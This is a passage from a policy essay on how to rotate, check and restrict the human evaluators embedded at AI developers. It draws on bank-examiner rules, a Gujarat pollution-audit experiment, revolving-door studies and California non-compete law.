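Replacing only the leader takes few resources, and it helps most where the leader negotiates redactions and decides what goes into the report. But a new leader, like a new examiner-in-charge at the OCC, still depends on what the rest of the team reports.

Replacing the whole organisation is the hardest option to arrange. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) estimated that the entire field of specialised safety evaluators, including government institutes, had a few hundred people, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would be about a third of its estimated staff, so few other organisations could take over such a posting at short notice. The successor would also face the same difficult first years as a new audit firm.

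If a second organisation reviews the on-site team's work, the team can stay and keep its knowledge of the site, and a reviewer who works elsewhere has no friends there to protect. The alternating bank regulators showed how much one examiner's ratings can reveal about another's. But an outside reviewer sees only the evidence that someone passes on. If the developer chooses that evidence, or can end the review, the second organisation depends on the developer as much as the first does.

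Anthropic may soon have two outside organisations assessing alignment. METR already does so, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will carry out alignment assessments and test safeguards. The two could check each other's conclusions if their agreements with Anthropic let them share evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators disclose how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. If evaluators lack that right, a company could settle a disagreement in private by accepting the milder report.

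### A rota for six posts

Suppose the six members serve three years each and one is replaced every six months. Just after a replacement, they have served 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, an average of 1.25 years. Just before the next replacement, each has served six months more, so the average always stays between 1.25 and 1.75 years.

Each newcomer arrives three months early to work beside the person they will replace. Six handovers over three years add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 person-years to the original 18, or about 8 percent. The developer hosts seven people for half of each year and six for the other half.

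The table compares this with replacing everyone on the same day every three years. Its last two rows use the earlier model, with a learning time of four months, knowledge that doesn't go out of date, and the assumption that newcomers learn at the normal rate during a handover.

| | One change every six months | Everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work in three years | 1.5 person-years | 1.5 person-years |
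| Most people on site | 7 | 12 |
| Average time in post | 1.25 to 1.75 years | 0 to 3 years |
| Team's site knowledge just after a change, without a handover | 79% | 0% |
| Team's site knowledge just after a change, with a handover | 90% | 53% |

The staggered schedule is better and needs the same number of extra person-years as the other. The evaluation organisation also has to find only one qualified recruit at a time instead of six.

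If the whole team starts together, its first members need terms of different lengths, from six months to three years, to reach this rota. The shortest terms should go to people with narrow subjects, because they can become useful quickly. The tenure limit should include the handover, which leaves each person alone in the post for two years and nine months and makes changes slightly more frequent.

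Resignations will disturb the schedule. If people left at the FDIC's 2025 rate of 20 percent a year, only about half would complete three years. The team would have about 2.7 changes a year instead of two, and many of the extra changes would come too suddenly for a handover. The organisation therefore needs at least one trained person in reserve.

A developer that approves each new overseer, as OpenAI does, can also disrupt the rotation, for example by delaying a successor to keep a friendly overseer in place. To make such delays public, an agreement could list the rotation dates in advance, set a deadline for each approval and let the evaluator publish any refusal.

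### Secrets that move with an overseer

A nuclear inspector who moves between plants learns little that one owner could use against another, but an overseer at an AI developer often needs to know what a rival would most like to learn. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access partly because it considers some information, such as details of computing power and training, too commercially sensitive to publish. An overseer who has studied those details and then moves to OpenAI could reveal some of them without handing over a document. For example, if they know that a training method failed at Anthropic, they could give that away by asking in surprise why OpenAI is trying it.

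Companies that share auditors may worry about such leaks, as Brundage and colleagues note. They suggest non-disclosure agreements, contractual liability for breaches and professional sanctions. These should deter deliberate leaks, but accidental hints are hard to notice and even harder to prove.

A broad non-disclosure agreement can also defeat the purpose of rotation. If it forbids an overseer to tell anyone what they saw, the overseer can't brief a successor or answer a second organisation's questions. The agreement should therefore name the people the overseer may tell, including the successor, the reviewers, the developer's board and any regulator with authority over the developer.

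Companies can also limit what each overseer learns. Brundage and colleagues describe several methods from other industries:

- In a clean room, reviewers examine sensitive material in an isolated space or computer system.
- A clean team sees confidential information but stays out of decisions in which it could create a conflict of interest.
- In a divided audit, different people examine different parts of the company.

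Apollo Research already follows a principle of "least privilege", sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. This makes each departure less risky for the AI developer, but it makes checking and handover harder. If only one member of a team has seen the training data, no teammate can question that person's interpretation of it or take over when they leave.

A team of six could instead work in three pairs, each with access to one sensitive subject. If the partners start 18 months apart, each pair replaces one member every 18 months and always includes someone with at least 18 months in the post. The company must then trust two people with each secret rather than one.

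#### Assignment by a central body

A central body could choose which overseers go to each developer, pay those overseers, and keep a register of what each one has seen. This would reduce evaluators' fear of losing access more than any other measure in this section, because the developer would no longer decide whom to invite back.

There is already some support for separating overseers' pay from the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which is paying Accenture, says pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

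Central assignment could make the secrecy problem worse if the body drew names at random. With five developers, four out of five random reassignments would send an overseer to a rival. The body could instead draw only from people who had not recently worked on the same subject at a competitor. But in a field of a few hundred specialists, that might leave very few candidates, and developers could often guess who was coming.

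The body would also need the power to place someone inside a developer without its consent, which no evaluator has today. Developers could grant this power by contract, but a contract they can cancel gives weaker protection than a law. The register would need strong security because a spy could use it to choose whom to approach.

#### Time away from the site

An overseer could also spend time off site between postings, since secrets lose value as they age. If site knowledge goes out of date at a rate of 1 per year, as in one case of the earlier model, about 37 percent of what an overseer knew is still current after one year and 14 percent after two. Some secrets, such as a general insight into why a method works, last longer, so a year away reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

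If everyone spends three years on site and one year off, six posts require eight people, with two off site at any time. Those two can design tests, train recruits and help check work at other companies, provided this doesn't expose them to a rival's secrets. The three-month handovers can come out of the off-site year. This rotation takes a third more staff than filling six posts with no breaks, but much of the off-site work would need doing anyway.

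After the year away, the organisation must choose between sending the overseer to a rival and sending them back. Going back protects the first company's secrets but revives old friendships. The NRC does not normally let resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities return to the same facility, even after a posting elsewhere. For AI evaluators, the choice should depend on what they have seen. It is safer to send someone who studied training methods back to the same company after a proper time-out, but someone who tested monitoring systems could do more good at a rival. Helping a developer avoid a competitor's monitoring flaw gives it little commercial advantage and makes everyone safer.

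### Testing the predecessor during a handover

A change of overseer is a rare chance to find out whether the departing one had become too lenient. The successor can reopen some of the questions the predecessor has closed, as long as they do so before learning the answers. In a three-month handover, this could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the team draws a random sample of closed questions and collects the evidence the predecessor had at the time.
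2. The successor answers each question in writing, without reading the earlier conclusions or discussing them with the team.
3. The predecessor explains any differences, and a reviewer from a second organisation decides which answer the evidence supports.
4. The two overseers then work side by side on questions that are still open.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a fuller version of this check for AI auditors, in which another auditor repeats an audit with equivalent access. They also want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. That would make the sampling easier, because a successor could recheck one claim without repeating the whole assessment.

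Anyone checking an earlier judgment must use evidence from the time it was made. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the monitoring flaws that METR had found. A successor who looked at the live system after that would not find that flaw and might wrongly conclude that the predecessor had been too harsh. The team therefore has to save the relevant logs, settings and drafts when it closes a question.

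Published conclusions are also hard to recheck independently, because any qualified successor will have read them. The most useful questions to recheck are those that never reached a report, such as a concern the predecessor dropped or an employee's complaint that led to nothing. A captured overseer would also leave the most evidence there, because dropping a concern attracts less attention than publishing a false conclusion.

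The sample should also include some findings against the company. A careless overseer is likely to be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. If the sample contained only questions closed without a finding, every mistake in it would favour the company, and carelessness could look like bias.

Suppose the predecessor wrongly closed one question in ten. A random sample of 20 closed questions has an 88 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of ten has a 65 percent chance. Rechecking 20 questions at a day each would take the first month of the handover.

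With a learning time of four months, the successor will have only 22 percent of the available site knowledge at the end of that month, so some disagreements will come from their own mistakes. Someone else therefore has to judge the differences, and the sample should favour questions that can be answered from documents and logs.

#### How long a handover should last

A newcomer may pick up more of the predecessor's outlook the longer a handover lasts, such as beliefs about which engineers never make mistakes and which complaints aren't worth pursuing.

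But on a staggered rota, shortening the handover would probably do little to protect the newcomer's independence, because the newcomer joins five colleagues who may share that outlook anyway. The newcomer would also know less than half as much after one month as after three. A handover of about three months, the usual length for the NRC's fuel facility residents, therefore seems reasonable if the newcomer reopens the closed questions first.

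The predecessor can split the handover notes into two files, one listing systems, contacts, unfinished checks and missing evidence, and the other giving opinions on how trustworthy people are and how serious each problem is. The successor can read the factual file on the first day and the opinions after completing the test.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for independent back-checks comes from a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a package of reforms at 473 industrial plants. Each plant had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements would have cost a typical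 plant's auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some.

The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, with a new draw at the start of the second year.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
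- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

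The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. A later summary by Duflo and colleagues puts the reduction in emissions at 28 percent and reports that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new one, where the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their readings. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

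#### Why it cannot isolate rotation

Duflo and colleagues tested all the reforms together and acknowledge that they can't tell how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. The yearly draw gave many plants a new auditor, but it also stopped them from choosing a lenient one. To isolate the effect of rotation, researchers would have to apply random assignment, central pay and back-checks to every plant, then let half of the plants keep their auditor for the second year.

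The old system already barred audit firms, at least on paper, from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the regulator enforced that rule, it did little good while plants could choose the next auditor and pay for a favourable report. If the rule wasn't enforced, the case shows only that an unenforced limit is useless.

The results may not carry over fully to AI developers. The Gujarat auditors often made up numbers, and an engineer could expose them by measuring the same chimney again. An embedded overseer is more likely to interpret ambiguous evidence generously than to invent data, and a second reader may honestly disagree with that interpretation. The plants also had good reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of nearly 10 percent of them in the year before the experiment. AI developers face no comparable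 penalty for a bad evaluation.

A developer could still support a fairer version of the missing experiment. When a posting ends, the evaluation organisation could randomly divide similar open questions between the successor and a colleague who is staying. If the successor reported many more problems, and a second organisation agreed with the successor's findings, that would be evidence that time on site had dulled the colleague's judgment.

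### Why counting findings is not enough

Small teams produce too few findings for evaluation managers to detect capture by watching whether an overseer's findings decline. Suppose an overseer reports 20 problems in the first year and 14 in the second. If problems turn up independently, the difference has a standard error (roughly how much it would vary by chance) of about √(20 + 14), or 5.8. The fall of six is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

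To detect a 30 percent fall at two standard errors, a common threshold, the first period needs *N* findings such that

0.3*N* = 2√(*N* + 0.7*N*), which gives *N* ≈ 76.

Even then, random variation would hide a real 30 percent fall about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 150 findings in the first period.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report ended with 12 issues. At that rate, with four reviews a year, the first 76 findings would take about 19 months, and a second period of the same length would end after a three-year posting was over. Short and colleagues could detect a 4 percent difference between factory auditors because they had nearly 17,000 audits. Even a clear decline in findings would be as hard to interpret as the fall in violations at factories.

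A back-check can be informative with far fewer cases than a comparison with last year's total, because it tests the overseer's judgment against the evidence. In Gujarat, where auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings, ten randomly chosen back-checks would have had about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one false report.

Managers can have an overseer's earlier work checked before a handover. A second organisation could re-examine a random fifth of the overseer's closed questions throughout the posting, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The overseer should know about these checks but not which questions the reviewers will pick, because they could otherwise take extra care over those and less over the rest.

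Overseers can also write down in advance what result would count as a problem, a form of pre-registration that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. If an overseer wrote in January that three missed alerts would be serious and in June calls five "minor", the January note lets a reviewer notice the change and ask whether there was a good reason for it.

Another way to test an overseer is to plant a flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A second organisation could do this by disabling one alert in a copy of a developer's monitoring system. The developer would have to cooperate, but as few of its staff as possible should know, since one of them might warn the overseer. If the flaw went unreported, the organisation would not know whether the overseer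 had missed it or decided to keep quiet.

Back-checks can expose individual mistakes quickly, but reviewers need many more checks to show that an overseer's judgment has worsened. If the share of wrongly closed questions rose from 10 to 20 percent during a posting, reviewers would need about 100 questions from the early period and 100 from the late one to detect the change at two standard errors. A team with two handovers a year and 20 reopened questions at each would take five years to collect those 200 questions. Five developers with similar teams could do it in one year by pooling their results.

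## Rules on jobs before and after a posting

Each rotation puts someone on the job market who knows an AI developer's systems from the inside. With a team of six on three-year terms, that happens twice a year at every developer. Many overseers will go on working for their evaluation organisation, but the company they have just assessed may value their knowledge more than any other employer does. Because terms are fixed, that company also knows in advance when to approach them. A tenure limit therefore needs an exit rule, usually a cooling-off period.

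### Riggs Bank

The American cooling-off rule for bank examiners came out of a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, and concealed them from its supervisor, the OCC, for two years. *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Equipo Nizkor has republished, gives the fullest account. It found that R. Ashley Lee, the OCC's examiner-in-charge at Riggs, told colleagues in July 2002 to leave their memorandum and working papers on the Pinochet accounts out of the agency's electronic files. About a month later, Lee accepted a job at the bank.

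By July 2004 Lee was the bank's chief risk officer. He testified that he did not recall giving the order, according to American Banker's *Riggs Puts Former OCC Examiner on Leave*. The OCC asked the Justice Department to review whether he had broken the law on former officials' dealings with their old agency, according to Probe International (2004). That December, Congress passed a one-year wait for senior examiners. *Job Provision Born of Riggs Scandal* (Day, 2004) traced the provision directly to the case.

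The sequence of events doesn't prove that the job was a reward. A five-year tenure limit wouldn't have helped either, because Lee had led the examinations only since 1998. The new rule would only have delayed his move by a year. The papers would still have been missing from the files, and only someone who checked them independently could have noticed.

### Who the exit rules cover

The table compares the bank rule with three other American exit rules.

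| Who leaves | What the rule does | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Senior bank examiners | Bars them from taking pay from the bank or a company that controls it | 1 year |
| Highly paid staff of the federal housing finance regulator | Bars them from taking pay from the mortgage companies it oversees | 2 years |
| Members of an audit team | Disqualifies their old firm as auditor if they take a senior financial reporting job at the client | 1 year |
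| Credit rating analysts | Makes the rating agency review ratings they worked on, if they join the company they rated | Ratings from the previous year |

The bank rule covers only examiners who served as a bank's "senior examiner" for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. Under the Federal Reserve's definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the work must be a substantial part of the examiner's duties and involve routine contact with the bank's staff. The OCC's definition also requires lead responsibility for examining the bank. The rule therefore doesn't cover junior examiners or many specialists. At an AI developer, a similar rule might cover the team leader but not the person who had spent two years studying the training data.

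Rotation creates another gap. An examiner-in-charge who reaches the five-year limit at one bank, moves to a different bank for eleven months and then resigns can join the first bank the next day, because they spent only one of their last twelve months on it. They have at least been away from it for eleven months, but a bank that had promised them a job could easily wait that long.

The ban covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant, but an examiner can go straight to a rival bank. An agency head can also waive the ban. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *One-year post-employment restriction*, the FDIC's chair must certify in writing that a waiver won't affect the integrity of supervision. If an examiner breaks the ban, the agency must seek a fine, an order removing the person from the industry, or both, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions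 for Senior Examiners* (2005).

Two variants would suit AI evaluators better. The credit union regulator's rule, *What special post-employment restrictions apply to senior examiners?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts both on-site and off-site work and gives a resident examiner as its example. A similar rule would cover an evaluator who negotiated redactions from another building. The housing finance rule, *Limitation on subsequent employment* in the U.S. Code, sets coverage by pay grade instead of job description, which leaves less room for argument over who was "senior".

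Under the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule, if a member of the audit team becomes, for example, the client's finance chief within a year, the audit firm can no longer audit that client. The rule doesn't ban the hire, but a company that wants to keep its auditor has to wait. The same rule could backfire at an AI developer, because a company that disliked its evaluator could get rid of the whole evaluating organisation by hiring one member of its team.

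### Whether job hopes make overseers lenient

An overseer thinking about their next job might go easy on a company that could hire them, or might be strict to show employers how much they can find. Research supports each motive in different settings.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, three of the economists who compared state and federal bank ratings, used publicly available CVs to trace when regulators moved to and from private jobs. They compared these moves with enforcement in each state. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency. The researchers favoured a "schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated regulation makes a regulator's knowledge worth more to banks.

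This is evidence against a general trade in favours, but state totals would not show whether an examiner had been lenient with one bank during a strict period.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal looked more closely at individual decisions in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough each case was by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher, but the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

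An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case shows a skill that many law firms want, and the win doesn't hurt most of those firms. An overseer who embarrasses Anthropic also shows skill, but Anthropic may be the employer they most want to impress.

Credit rating analysts are in a position closer to that of overseers inside an AI developer, because some leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared each departing analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left. Real changes in the company's finances should affect both ratings, so the second agency's rating served as a control. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and those ratings became less informative. The study found no sign that the same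 analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

That last result may explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Someone can judge nearly everyone carefully and be lenient only towards the company that will hire them. A study of an agency's overall strictness would miss that leniency.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar pattern among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Many examiners leave for firms that file patent applications. Within a technical field, the patent office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners cannot pick the strongest ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted about 15 percent more patents to firms that later hired them.

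The examiners were also more generous to other firms where they might have wanted a job, such as those near their old universities, which suggests that firms weren't simply hiring examiners who already liked their work. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring, and the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, judging by later citations. This looks more like examiners trying to improve their job prospects than an agreed bargain, so a rule that forbids only explicit deals would miss most of it.

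Embedded overseers resemble the rating analysts and patent examiners more than the SEC lawyers, because they judge a likely employer. They also judge only one company for months or years, so they have no other cases to show they can be strict. The patent result is more worrying for AI evaluation than the ratings result, because examiners became lenient before they had a job offer to disclose.

Overseers barred only from joining the host company would still have some incentive to be strict, since strictness could impress a rival developer. Barring them from every developer would remove that incentive and leave them far fewer jobs, but it would also prevent moves to rivals, which carry the greatest risk of leaking secrets. A reasonable compromise would bar overseers from joining the host for a year and, at rivals, from working on the subjects they had studied during their posting.

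### Job talks and staff moves at AI evaluators

In the clearest known case, a METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic during the November 2026 assessment. METR disclosed the talks, and it correctly answered "No" to the employment question in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that someone could pass this check while holding a job offer from the company, or the week after leaving it.

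He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, where authors must treat competing interests as relevant if they arose within 48 months before submission. His examples include two people who had worked for OpenAI:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which lists him among its technical staff. He has a credit for evaluations and infrastructure in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job there.
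- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

Neither example shows that a past job affected a finding. A former employee may defend old colleagues or hold a grudge. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy, which gives little reason to expect him to be lenient. Readers still need to know about the job to judge for themselves.

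Bak-Coleman is right about the employment question, but AEF-1 also has a broader rule requiring evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Job talks plainly fit that description, and METR disclosed them. However, the broader rule relies on each evaluator to recognise a conflict. The Forum could fix this by requiring evaluators to answer whether anyone on the team has worked or consulted for the company or a competitor in the past four years, and whether anyone has discussed a job with either since the assessment began.

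METR's own policy sets a more demanding test than the AEF-1 question. The policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), requires METR to write down each potential conflict and how the affected staff contributed. METR must then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if it published all this. This is a good question, but METR answers it about its own work. When people involved in the Forum responded to the essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, he replied with his criticism of the employment check.

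He also describes staff moving more widely between companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the Forum's members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. If METR and Transluce back-checked each other's work, a reviewer might be judging a former colleague or a possible future employer, even if neither organisation had any tie to the developer.

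Other evaluators' published rules leave similar gaps. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, but does not mention job-seeking. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. A job offer that depended on the findings would break this rule, but a company could make such an offer without stating the condition.

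American government employees face a much stricter rule. Under section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, they may not take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job, unless they get a waiver. A federal official in the METR evaluator's position would normally have had to step aside. Federal ethics rules also generally bar officials from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

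Evaluators could adopt both rules. An overseer who starts job talks with a company they evaluate would tell their manager the same day and stop work on that company, and someone from outside the team would re-examine their recent judgments. The law on credit rating agencies already requires a similar review when an analyst joins a company they rated. For AI evaluators, the review should go back at least a year, because the patent examiners' leniency came before any offer. It should also include findings that never reached a report.

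People who move from a developer to an evaluator bring knowledge of the company that would take an outsider months to acquire. Barring them from assessing their old employer for a year would waste some of that knowledge, but in the meantime they could assess other companies and tell colleagues where to look. They should also sell any shares in their old employer before they assess it, as Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators imply.

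### What a cooling-off period would cost

An unpaid ban could drive away good recruits, because the gap in pay between overseers and developers is mainly in shares. According to Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, METR advertised a cyberforensics job in September 2026 at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. METR has described its pay on its recruitment page as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A new employee might get much more or less.

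Suppose a job at a developer is worth *D* more per year than the next best job, the ban lasts *b* years and the posting *T* years. If a recruit sees a probability *q* that they would otherwise go straight to the developer, the ban costs them an expected

*qbD*/*T* for each year of the posting.

If *D* is $1.5 million, the ban lasts one year and the posting lasts three, someone certain to move would lose $500,000 for each year served, about as much as METR's advertised salary. Someone who put the chance of moving at one in five would expect to lose $100,000 a year. If the ban covers only the host and other developers would pay nearly as much, both *D* and the loss are far smaller.

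These rules would most deter people who already planned to join the developer. That is partly a benefit, because those people have the strongest reason to judge it leniently. But in a field of a few hundred specialists, some of them will be among the best available, and an evaluator that loses them will take longer to understand each company.

Someone also has to support an overseer who can't take the job they were offered. The evaluation organisation could keep them on full pay for a year after the posting. At the midpoint of METR's advertised salary range, that is about $490,000 per person. For a team of six with two departures a year, this would add nearly $1 million a year, or a third of the team's salaries. METR could afford this with its recent funding, but a smaller evaluator might struggle. Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for the work they commission,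 so it might pass some of the expense on to the developer through its fees.

The cheapest solution is to give the person useful work, for example by letting a year off site between postings count as the cooling-off period. That period should start on the last day the person does any work on the company, including editing the report on it. People who leave the evaluator during that year could work for a university, a government or another kind of company. The evaluator could pay an allowance to anyone who still can't find a job, as the European Central Bank does for some former staff left without work by its cooling-off rules.

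### California's limits on a private ban

Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all based in California, where a cooling-off clause in an employment contract is probably unenforceable. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company.

In the leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), an auditing firm had made a tax manager agree not to do similar work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving. The California Supreme Court held the clause invalid and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. An evaluator could argue that its clause protects the public rather than its own business, but the statute contains no exception for that purpose. Since 2024, California has also made it unlawful for an employer to include a void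 non-compete clause in a contract, so an evaluator would take a risk merely by asking staff to sign one.

The evaluator could instead ask the developer to promise not to hire the overseers for a year, though the law on such promises is less settled. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a client's promise not to hire a consultancy's staff for a year after their contract ended. The clause covered even employees who had never worked for that client, and the court left open whether it would enforce a narrower one. A clause limited to people who had served inside the developer would have a better chance. But a 2024 amendment confirmed that section 16600 can also apply when the person restrained didn't sign the contract, which makes any such clause riskier.

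Without a contract, a developer can still announce a policy of not hiring recent overseers. It could abandon the policy when it badly wanted to hire someone, so the policy should at least commit it to publishing each exception. A lasting ban would need legislation like the federal law on bank examiners, which applies in California too.

Rules about an overseer's current work face much less legal difficulty than a ban on their next job. California law doesn't prevent an evaluator from requiring staff to report talks about a new job, taking anyone in such talks off the assessment, and having someone else recheck that person's judgments. The evaluator can adopt these rules without waiting for Congress or the developer.
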